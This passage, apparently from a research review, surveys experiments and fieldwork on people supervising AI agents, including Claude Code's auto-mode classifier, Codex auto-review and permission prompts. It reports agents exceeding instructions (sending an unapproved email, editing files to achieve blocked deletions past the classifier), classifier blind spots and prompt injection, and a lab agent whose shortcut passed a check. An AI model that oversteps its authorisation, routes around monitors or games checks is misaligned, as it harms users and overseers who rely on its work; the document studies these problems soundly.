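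| What the tests leave untested | "No test includes a partial refund" | Suggested only |
| Links into the trace | From €640 to the hotel's entries on the card statement | Included in the final display, not tested separately |

The balanced Magentic-UI comparison tested four of the five items together and found that checking was faster but detection did not rise. Because the items were tested together, the comparison can't show whether one helped and another, such as the green check marks, did harm.

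In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge AI-written plans and the drafts that followed from them. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed about the project, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed or failed, some did both, and the rest did neither. Naming assumptions reduced overreliance the most without making the work feel more demanding, although people thought the other exercise was more helpful. This supports drawing attention to assumptions, but the participants had to name them themselves. Reading a list that an agent has prepared takes less thought and may help less.

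Evidence for links comes partly from AI reviewers. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for scientific research, had AI auditors look for incorrect claims in the records of research projects. The auditors missed some errors, which showed that having the trace isn't enough if the relevant evidence is hard to find in it. People presumably have the same difficulty, and participants in the Magentic-UI study liked being able to jump from a requirement to the page that supported it.

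Dissanayake and colleagues propose stating what the tests leave out, but they didn't test the idea. It seems the most promising of the untested ideas because it addresses the point at which most of their participants failed. A line saying that no test includes two back-to-back classes would almost reveal the timetable defect, but an agent that has never considered back-to-back classes won't write that line.

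The same problem affects requirements and assumptions, which the researchers wrote by hand for the Magentic-UI displays. An agent that overlooks a hotel's refund won't report that it assumed there were no refunds. The office manager can partly avoid this problem by writing the requirements herself before the work starts. If "subtract refunds" is on her list, the agent has to say something about refunds, and she can ask for the card entry that proves it. A product could also leave out the green marks and highlight only requirements that are unmet or unconfirmed, as one participant in the second Magentic-UI study partly suggested. Nobody has tested whether that would make people less confident in wrong answers.

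## Experiments on plans, checkpoints and stepping in while the agent works

The office manager can write a list of requirements before work starts, which can also guide the agent while it works. If she sees the agent going wrong, she can stop it before it pays anyone. Experiments suggest that planning can prevent some problems. People are less reliable at stepping in once a problem starts, and they sometimes make a good plan worse.

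### Four ways to oversee an agent on live websites

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of oversight designs. In their experiment, 48 participants used computer-use agents, which operate a browser or desktop much as a person would, on live websites under four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how the user and the agent divided the work and in how closely the user was involved while the agent ran.

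Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies. But once such an action was visible, planning did not help users nearly as much to stop or correct it. In general, the choice of strategy affected how many problems people faced more reliably than how well they dealt with them. No strategy received the best participant ratings on every measure.

Preventing problematic actions can help a lot even if people get no better at intervening. If planning halved the number of these actions and a supervisor stopped 40% of the rest, 30% of the original number would still get through. Without a plan, the supervisor would have to stop 70% to do as well.

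Whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for their judgment. When an agent fills in a payment form, choosing the wrong J. Meyer looks the same as choosing the right one, so a pause button doesn't help much. In a preliminary study, Dissanayake and colleagues similarly found that people often decided whether to check further based on whether the result visibly worked.

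### When people edit the plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement in planning and in execution separately. The study analyzed results from 248 online participants, who each did six everyday tasks in a simulation with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into a single action, such as a bank transfer. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Those who checked actions could approve them, comment on them or replace them with their own.

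Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws. The table shows how often the final result was right.

| Task | Neither | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card (flawed plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair (flawed plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
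| Book flights (sound plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly, because involvement helped in some tasks and hurt in others. In the currency task, the user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent took only one action per step, so it always left one out. A few people fixed this by splitting the step. People who could only check actions never got the right result, because they couldn't add a step.

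The plan for the alarms needed no fixes, and letting people edit it cut the success rate from about 92% to 78%. The plan for the trip to Japan was also sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Having people check the agent's actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%, though most people still ended up with the wrong trip.

Approving a plan can't catch mistakes the agent makes when carrying it out. Of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan, 235 (33%) gave a wrong result. In nearly all of these, the agent either got a detail of an action wrong or failed to produce a usable action.

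He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan. They counted trust as well calibrated when someone trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other. The score was about 50% in all four groups, so being involved made no difference. People would score 50% by guessing, or by trusting every plan when half of the plans are flawed. Participants who couldn't edit the plans expressed distrust in only about 13% of their judgments of flawed ones. One participant who could edit wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

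This measure is a little unfair to them, because even a supervisor who graded every plan perfectly would often be wrong about the result. The agent carried out the credit card plan correctly in 78% of the fully automatic runs, so trusting it was reasonable even though it counted as flawed. The plan for Japan counted as sound but led to the wrong trip 94% of the time.

Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People were less confident about whichever stage they had taken part in, but they were no better at telling which plans or results to trust.

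### Why the two experiments differ

Planning seems useful in one of these experiments and unreliable in the other, partly because they compared different things. Every agent in *Plan-Then-Execute* worked from a plan, so the experiment can show the effect of letting people edit a plan but not of having one. Chen and colleagues compared plan-based strategies with other strategies.

They also counted different things. An agent that follows a plan may take fewer problematic actions and still book the wrong trip. GPT-3.5-turbo was an old model by 2025, and the rule of one action per step created a way to fail that an agent on a live website wouldn't necessarily face. The success rates are therefore a poor guide to current agents. The finding that people trust plausible plans will probably hold for longer, because better models write more plausible plans.

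Neither experiment gives much reason to expect people to fix a mistake just because they can see it. Together, they suggest that the office manager should add details that only she knows to the plan, such as "subtract refunds", and be more cautious about rewriting the agent's working steps.

To make plans easier to judge, He and colleagues propose showing the action the agent expects to take beside each step. In the currency task, people would then have seen one transaction where there should have been two. The agent could also do a trial run in a simulation, so that users can see the outcome before deciding whether to change anything.

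Mittal and colleagues would organize the display by goals and sub-goals instead of listing actions in order, and let the user intervene at each update. If the agent decided halfway through to pay only the claims with receipts, the manager would see this as a change to what she had asked for, whereas in an ordinary trace it might be one of 40 lines.

### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

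Dark patterns are website designs that deliberately mislead visitors, for example by ticking a box in advance or asking a confusing question. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built websites for 16 tasks, each with one dark pattern. Their 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. Participants watched recordings of the agent so that its behavior was the same for everyone. Letting the video play counted as approval, and skipping counted as an objection.

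Tang and colleagues report that people were less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks when they were supervising, but their published rates show an improvement in only ten. In the other six, the share of people who avoided the trick was 100% either way in four and fell in two. Averaged over all 16 tasks, it rose from 72% to 85%.

Operator may deserve much of the credit. When the researchers had tested it without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Splitting the tasks this way gives a better idea of what the supervisors contributed:

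| What Operator did by itself | People alone avoided the trick | Supervisors avoided the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the trick (11 tasks) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user (5 tasks) | 33% | 54% |

People did better when the agent stopped than when they worked alone, but they still fell for the trick nearly half the time. When a website falsely implied that visitors had to register, 40% of people avoided this trick when working alone, but only 25% did when supervising the agent. With about 11 people per task and condition, the results for any single trick are very uncertain.

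All 16 tasks contained a trick, so the experiment can't show how often supervisors stop an agent for no good reason. A person who stopped every task would have had a perfect score. People often avoided a trick without noticing it, because they ended the task when Operator did something else unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions.

Supervising also narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent was doing. They said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones". Another accepted Operator's choice of trash bags, then returned to the website and decided they might be too small.

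Part of the problem was the screen, which showed the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed things as a result. Thirteen had to guess at the reasons for Operator's choices, such as whether a product was the cheapest. Many commercial agents use a similar layout. Tang and colleagues suggest marking what the agent has read, and anything suspicious, directly on the web page, so the supervisor has only one place to look.

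Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms and search through settings, but many wanted to make important decisions themselves, especially about money. One asked for the top three choices instead of a finished decision. Showing the alternatives on the screen would also counteract the narrowing of attention.

### When the agent asks because it is unsure

Operator stopped mostly for particular types of action, such as creating an account or sharing a location. An agent could instead create a checkpoint whenever it doubts its answer. This would take less of the supervisor's time than regular checkpoints, but it helps only if the agent doubts the answers that are likely to be wrong and the supervisor can resolve the doubt.

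*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people can add at such moments, using questions instead of agent tasks. The questions covered factual knowledge, long texts, difficult science and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence. The researchers selected the 191 questions on which its confidence was lowest and showed people the model's two most likely answers to each, with a short explanation of each answer.

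On the 122 questions reserved for the final test, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% with the two answers. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time. Help from the model improved people's accuracy by 9.9 percentage points, but they beat the model alone by only 0.6 points, which is less than one question out of 122.

People improved mostly by accepting the model's correct answers. Seeing its suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but only by 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could easily be chance. Participants tended to fixate on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, they could also take a wrong suggestion as a shortcut instead of reading carefully.

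These questions were also hard for people, so overreliance alone isn't to blame. The difficulty extended beyond the questions the model doubted. In a larger set of 952 questions, people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9%. Choosing between their answers according to confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. But the participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected many more of the model's mistakes.

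In some areas, the model's confidence was also a poor guide to whether its answers were right. On questions about deception, it was no better than chance. Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into smaller ones and pass on those it doubted. This worked well for long texts but not for deception, because the model chose to ask about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and never about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

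An office manager has an advantage over these participants because she knows some of the things her agent would be unsure about. For example, she can probably tell which J. Meyer went on the business trip. People gave weight to the first suggestion, which is another reason to show her both payees without recommending either. But the agent would never ask her about the hotel refund, because it isn't unsure about that.

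### What an interruption costs

Even a good question from an agent can interrupt someone at a bad time. Interruption researchers often measure the disruption by the resumption lag, which is how long a person takes to resume a task after returning to it. They have also found natural breakpoints at which interruptions disrupt people least, which fits the advice from drone research to interrupt people between tasks. Checkpoints saved time for Zhou's 48 participants, but those checkpoints didn't interrupt other work.

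Agents make this harder because they may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment. A supervisor who turns to other work still has to keep the agent in mind. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents every day. One said a task could finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often stayed to watch for mistakes, and one of them had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But most found the trace hard to follow. Eleven sometimes switched to other work, and seven used their phones or social media.

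The researchers then built a side chat that can answer questions about what the agent is doing. It also lists decisions the agent made that the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, and suggests further ideas. Sixteen people made short videos or simple web applications, once with the side chat and once without.

| While the agent worked | Without the side chat | With the side chat |
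|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waits during which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 (46%) | 7 of 63 (11%) |
| Share of waiting time spent on other tabs | 35% | 13% |

The side chat helped people notice gaps in their instructions that they would otherwise have found only in the finished work. They also felt more involved and less distracted, but they reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing. Suggestions about steps too far ahead took the most effort.

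The evidence from Pu and colleagues is about attention, and they didn't measure whether people caught more errors. The participants all worked for a large technology company and shared their screens with a researcher, which may have made them less likely to turn to something else. Their waits were also short. A supervisor can do little else that is useful during a wait of 75 seconds, so a question barely interrupts her. If the agent works for 40 minutes, she will probably be busy with something else, so it should save its routine questions for a single checkpoint. If it is about to do something irreversible, it should still interrupt her at once or wait for her answer before it acts.

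### Which actions people want to approve

Interruptions also bother people less when they want to be asked. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, students rated several statements from 1 to 5, including ones about how much they trusted the agent and wanted it to ask before acting.

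| Task | Stakes | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | High | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Only the email stood out, because all 20 students objected that the agent had sent it without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One student had told the agent to send it but still expected to review it first. Most students thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that people are unhappy about an action they hadn't authorized even when the agent did it competently. In a milder case, involving the schedule, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved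 a file they hadn't asked for.

Stakes alone can't explain these preferences, because the assignment check had the highest stakes and the lowest demand for approval. The agent only recommended which file to submit, and the student could look at the file before doing anything with it. The email reached another person and couldn't be recalled. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate the effect of reaching another person from the effect of being irreversible. Testing a message that only the sender could see, or one that the sender could recall, might show which matters more.

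The students' wishes, like those of the people who supervised Operator, support a checkpoint before an agent sends something or spends money. But wishes are a less useful guide to silent defects. An agent that picked an old version of the assignment would have produced such a defect, yet the students were no keener to verify the result of that task than of the others. The office manager would probably insist on approving the four payments, but she might not think to ask how the agent matched claims with card statements, where it overlooked the refund.

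## Permission prompts: one company's experiment and usage records

Coding agents have often asked permission for nearly every action, not only for important ones like the unapproved email that the students objected to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to request approval for every file it wrote and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, the company made an automatic check called auto mode the default, replacing most of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on how well people answer permission prompts and with records of how users answer them at work.

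### What replaced the prompts

A developer who approves an agent's actions manually may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Developers who tired of this could run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, but a sandbox takes work to maintain and gets in the way when the agent needs the internet. They could also turn off the prompts, which takes no work but leaves no protection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents auto mode as a middle ground.

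When the agent proposes an action, the software first applies any rules the user has set. It then allows read-only actions and edits to most files in the project folder without further checks. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier looks for actions that destroy data, send it to outsiders or go beyond what the user asked for.

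The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no verdict that leans toward blocking. It reasons through the case and decides again only if that verdict is to block. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions. The quick verdict alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Including this material also made the classifier worse at catching actions that users hadn't authorized. That fits the restaurant recommendation experiment, in which longer traces did not make AI reviewers clearly better at telling good work from bad.

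After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. Newer versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

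### One dangerous command per person

For the experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked on code in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and the classifier judged the same commands.

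| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than the classifier alone, or about one in every 175 dangerous commands.

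If each session has 50 prompts and each prompt takes five seconds to answer, the 1,053 testers would spend about 73 hours on prompts to stop those six extra dangerous commands, or about 12 hours per command. In ordinary work, stopping each one would take much more time, because most sessions contain no dangerous command.

People also tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They blocked 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the two had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. Perhaps the commands the classifier missed looked less dangerous to people too. Wang and colleagues described this problem of overlapping misses.

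The table also raises a doubt about returning to manual approval after repeated blocks. Testers approved 800 (85%) of the 937 commands that the classifier had blocked. A user prompted after three blocks has more reason to be suspicious than the testers had and may check more carefully, but the experiment didn't test prompts that follow a warning.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline is consistent with the vigilance research, but it is less clear how much of it comes from fatigue, because people who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic could have ruled this out by randomizing when each person saw the dangerous command, but it doesn't say whether it did.

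Fatigue within a session can explain only a small part of the failure. Unlike the fresh reviewer in Turan's capacity model, these testers were already letting through about 83% of dangerous commands near the start. Shorter sessions or more breaks might have raised the overall catch rate from 14% to 17%, which would still be very low. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or may not have understood the commands.

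### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had no stake in the code, and little reason to protect a practice environment if they thought it contained nothing valuable. People may be more careful with their own work. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and every session contained a dangerous command. Such commands are much rarer in real work, and people usually miss more of what they rarely see. The detection rate at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher to come near the classifier's.

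The experiment also gives no false alarm rate for the testers, so it can't show how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. Figures from elsewhere allow a rough estimate. Claude Code's users reject 3% of all requests. If the testers rejected harmless requests at the same rate, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8, slightly above the 0.6 of the programmers who judged AI-written assertions. With the 0.4% false alarm rate from the earlier test, the classifier's d′ would be about 3.9.

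Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the results support a change that lets customers run its agents for longer. The company reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, but Anthropic commissioned the study and published the results. The gap between 143 and 937 is too large for small choices in the analysis to explain. The choice of commands matters more, because the classifier might have done much worse with less clearly dangerous ones.

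Nobody in the experiment reviewed a plan or a finished result. The study is strong evidence against relying on people to approve actions one by one, but it doesn't show that they would do better if they checked at the end. The participants who fixed 39% of silent defects in finished code did better than these testers, but they had minutes for each task and knew the code might be wrong.

In auto mode, the main human check is often the review of finished work. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and verify web pages in auto mode before engineers review the finished pull requests. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their pull requests in the morning. With fewer prompts to answer, these engineers have more time for review, but they still face the limits that code review studies have found.

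### What users approve and reject at work

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click without reading. It may well be right, but the rate alone is weak evidence, as it was with drug alerts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. That reviewer approves about 99% of requests, which doesn't show that it approves them without reading them.

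The 97% figure also covers only the prompts that people still saw. According to Anthropic, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without asking, and some of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. The figure therefore partly leaves out the people most tired of prompts, and counting every action would suggest even less supervision.

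Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. This suggests that people think harder about plans, but there are other explanations. A user can respond to a plan by choosing to keep planning and telling the agent what to change, which presumably counts as a rejection. Many rejections may therefore come from users who found nothing wrong but wanted to add a detail or changed their minds. People who ask for a plan may also have harder tasks or stronger opinions about how to do them.

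A plan also contains more to object to. Suppose it has 16 parts and a user objects to each with probability 3%, independently. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. The gap could therefore arise even if people read each part of a plan no more carefully than a permission prompt. Settling this would require evidence beyond rejection rates, such as a count of how many flawed plans people accept.

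### Harm in real sessions

The closest evidence to actual harm comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged. The account owners had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how severe the harm was, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.

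Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they can differ even if both modes are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which cause serious harm. If the monitoring flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, and these include all the harmful ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%. The monitoring might flag auto mode more often because the agent works longer without stopping. But longer sessions also give an agent more chances to do harm, so the comparison could instead understate auto mode's advantage.

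Users also chose which mode to work in. Auto mode was not yet the default, and in March Anthropic had said that auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Anyone who followed this advice kept manual approval for the work in which a mistake could do the most damage, so one would expect more serious harm in manual sessions even if the prompts worked well.

The grading may also favor auto mode, because a grading model that shares some of the classifier's blind spots will overlook some of the harm the classifier let through. Together, these problems make the comparison much weaker evidence than the experiment, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands. The comparison still suggests that auto mode had not caused an obvious rise in serious harm.

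### Ambiguous requests and unchecked edits

The classifier does less well when it is unclear what the user has authorized. For its early tests, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

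Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested an early version of auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests. The user's goal was clear, but not which items the agent should change or how much risk was acceptable. The 128 requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. When the usual command for deleting something wasn't available, agents often edited a file to the same effect. But even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because they chose cases much harder than those in ordinary work.

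After a test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about what it was protecting, and its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier still doesn't check edits to most project files. This is reasonable for code, because developers can usually restore an earlier version, but it would be riskier for a list of payees that another program used to send money.

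The classifier might have caught one of the two mistakes in the expenses task. Anthropic designed it partly around a case in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent chose the job with the closest name. The classifier should block this because the user never said which job to cancel. Choosing between two people called J. Meyer is a similar guess. But the classifier would have no reason to block the hotel refund, because the manager did ask the agent to pay that employee, and a check for dangerous actions doesn't test whether €640 should be €460.

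In a blog post with the same title as the company's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constantly asking people for approval doesn't make them safe. But he notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The classifier explains little of this result, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against the company's latest models with the permission checks turned off.

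Willison wants independent confirmation of these results. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the package's tests. If the download tool steals data, the command may look like a normal part of the job, and he doesn't see how auto mode could stop it. He would rather limit what an agent can reach, so that a bad decision does less harm whoever makes it.

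### Rival products and high-stakes work

OpenAI relies more on such limits. Codex works freely inside a sandbox and needs approval only to go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after three, so the user got three questions instead of 720. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, but it can't detect harm that an agent does inside the sandbox.

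Repeated rejections stop the process, as they do in auto mode. OpenAI's *Auto-review* sets the limit at three in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI still recommends that people start with manual approval for most tasks, and users of its desktop app have to enable the automatic reviewer in the settings.

GitHub's Copilot also uses manual approval by default in the code editor VS Code. Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development* recommends this setting for sensitive work and for people still learning what the agent does. Users can instead allow all actions or choose Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions and work until the task is complete (GitHub, 2026). Companies can prevent employees from skipping the prompts, as GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) explains.

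Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands does not necessarily contradict this advice, because it measured how people answer routine prompts. Someone who gets two requests a week, both about the company's main database, may read them properly. In March, Anthropic accepted that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checks every action.

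Users can follow this advice by writing a rule that always asks them about certain commands. But as Anthropic describes the order of checks, the user's answer seems to replace the classifier's verdict instead of adding to it. If a user approves prompts as readily as the testers did, the rule makes her most dangerous commands less safe. It would be better to run such a command only when both the user and the classifier allow it.

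## Interviews and fieldwork with people who supervise agents

Records of permission prompts show only which button people pressed. To learn why they pressed it and what else they did to keep the agent under control, researchers have interviewed and surveyed people who supervise agents and visited them at work. These studies can show what people check and why, but not how many errors they miss, because the people themselves usually don't know.

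### Control before, during and after the task

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, conducted in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight work. The table gives an example of each, with a rough equivalent for the expenses task.

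| Kind of work | What a developer did | In the expenses task |
|---|---|---|
| Control set in advance | Listed things the agent must never delete | The manager blocks changes to saved bank details |
| Co-planning | Wrote the crucial piece of code and left the rest to the agent | She works out one claim with a refund as a model |
| Real-time monitoring | Grew suspicious when a run took unusually long | She wonders why 30 receipts have taken an hour |
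| Review afterwards | Went through the changed files, starting with the key ones | She checks the largest payments first |

The division partly reflects the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after a run. It is still useful because these developers put a lot of work into instructions and plans, which studies that time only the final review would miss. They also split large tasks into pieces small enough to test separately.

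Planning was hard because agents could take instructions too literally. One developer imagined asking for a program that plans a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent would build the stop at T into the program, but he wanted a setting for how long to stop there.

Few of the developers watched their agents work. On production software they mostly delegated small tasks, which one said took "a few dozen seconds to a minute", so there was little to watch. Correcting an agent halfway also worked badly. One developer found that new instructions didn't get it back on track, so he would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again, losing the good steps along with the bad ones.

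A later survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), suggests that more people watch their agents. Of 203 developers surveyed in August and September 2026, 57% said they monitored the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The share may be higher because agents were doing longer tasks by then, or because people overstate how much they watch. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

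According to the theories of control discussed earlier, the right check depends on the task. In this survey, how much freedom people gave an agent depended much more on the person than on the task. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained about 2%. Most of the variation remains unexplained, and some of it may come from different developers giving agents more freedom in different activities. Still, the figures suggest that many people have a general habit of delegating a lot or a little.

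The respondents were volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. The researchers also discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished implausibly fast.

### Shortcuts in reviewing finished work

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed talked most about reviewing finished work, and many had ways to avoid reviewing all of it. One shortcut was to treat the agent's plan as an account of what it had done. A developer who did this said he looked at the plan and the final result and didn't care what happened in between. That is risky, because in *Plan-Then-Execute*, a third of the runs with a top-rated plan gave a wrong result.

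Developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One always asked the agent to run the tests and show him the results, which were easier to review than the code. Another argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. This position is coherent, but it relies entirely on the tests, and someone still has to think of cases like the back-to-back classes or the refund when writing them.

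Developers also commonly skimmed function names or the agent's summary. One had the agent draw a diagram of any large change to check whether the main parts were connected properly, though such a diagram can leave out whatever the agent overlooked.

Finally, some trusted the agent because they didn't know enough to disagree. One had released a feature written in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit". His review probably caught few mistakes that take knowledge of Go to spot, though it was thorough by the usual measures. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. That helps if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents that both compare claims only with receipts will agree that the hotel guest is owed €640.

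Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can take in everything an agent does. That seems fair, but the researchers didn't examine the code, so the interviews can't show which shortcuts are safe enough and which regularly let errors through.

### One fly in place of the group

Fieldwork can get closer to actual mistakes. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describe a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. They argue that effective oversight has four components:

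- knowledge of what the system can do and how it tends to fail
- observation of its steps and assumptions as well as its output
- control over what it may do and how
- intervention in time to correct a failure

Intervention depends on the other three. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. Passi and Singh think companies building agents have mostly added ways to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to design than a usable account of the agent's work.

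In one of the laboratory's tasks, the agent took a shortcut that the team discovered only by reviewing how the agent had worked. Researchers had filmed a group of fruit flies while a light went on and off, and the agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent instead used one fly with a lot of data to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed.

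In an invented example, four flies average 6, 9, 11 and 14 millimeters per second, for a group average of 10. Using only one fly is an equally bad method whichever fly the agent picks, but an agent that picks the third is off by 1 and may pass, while one that picks the fourth is off by 4 and probably fails.

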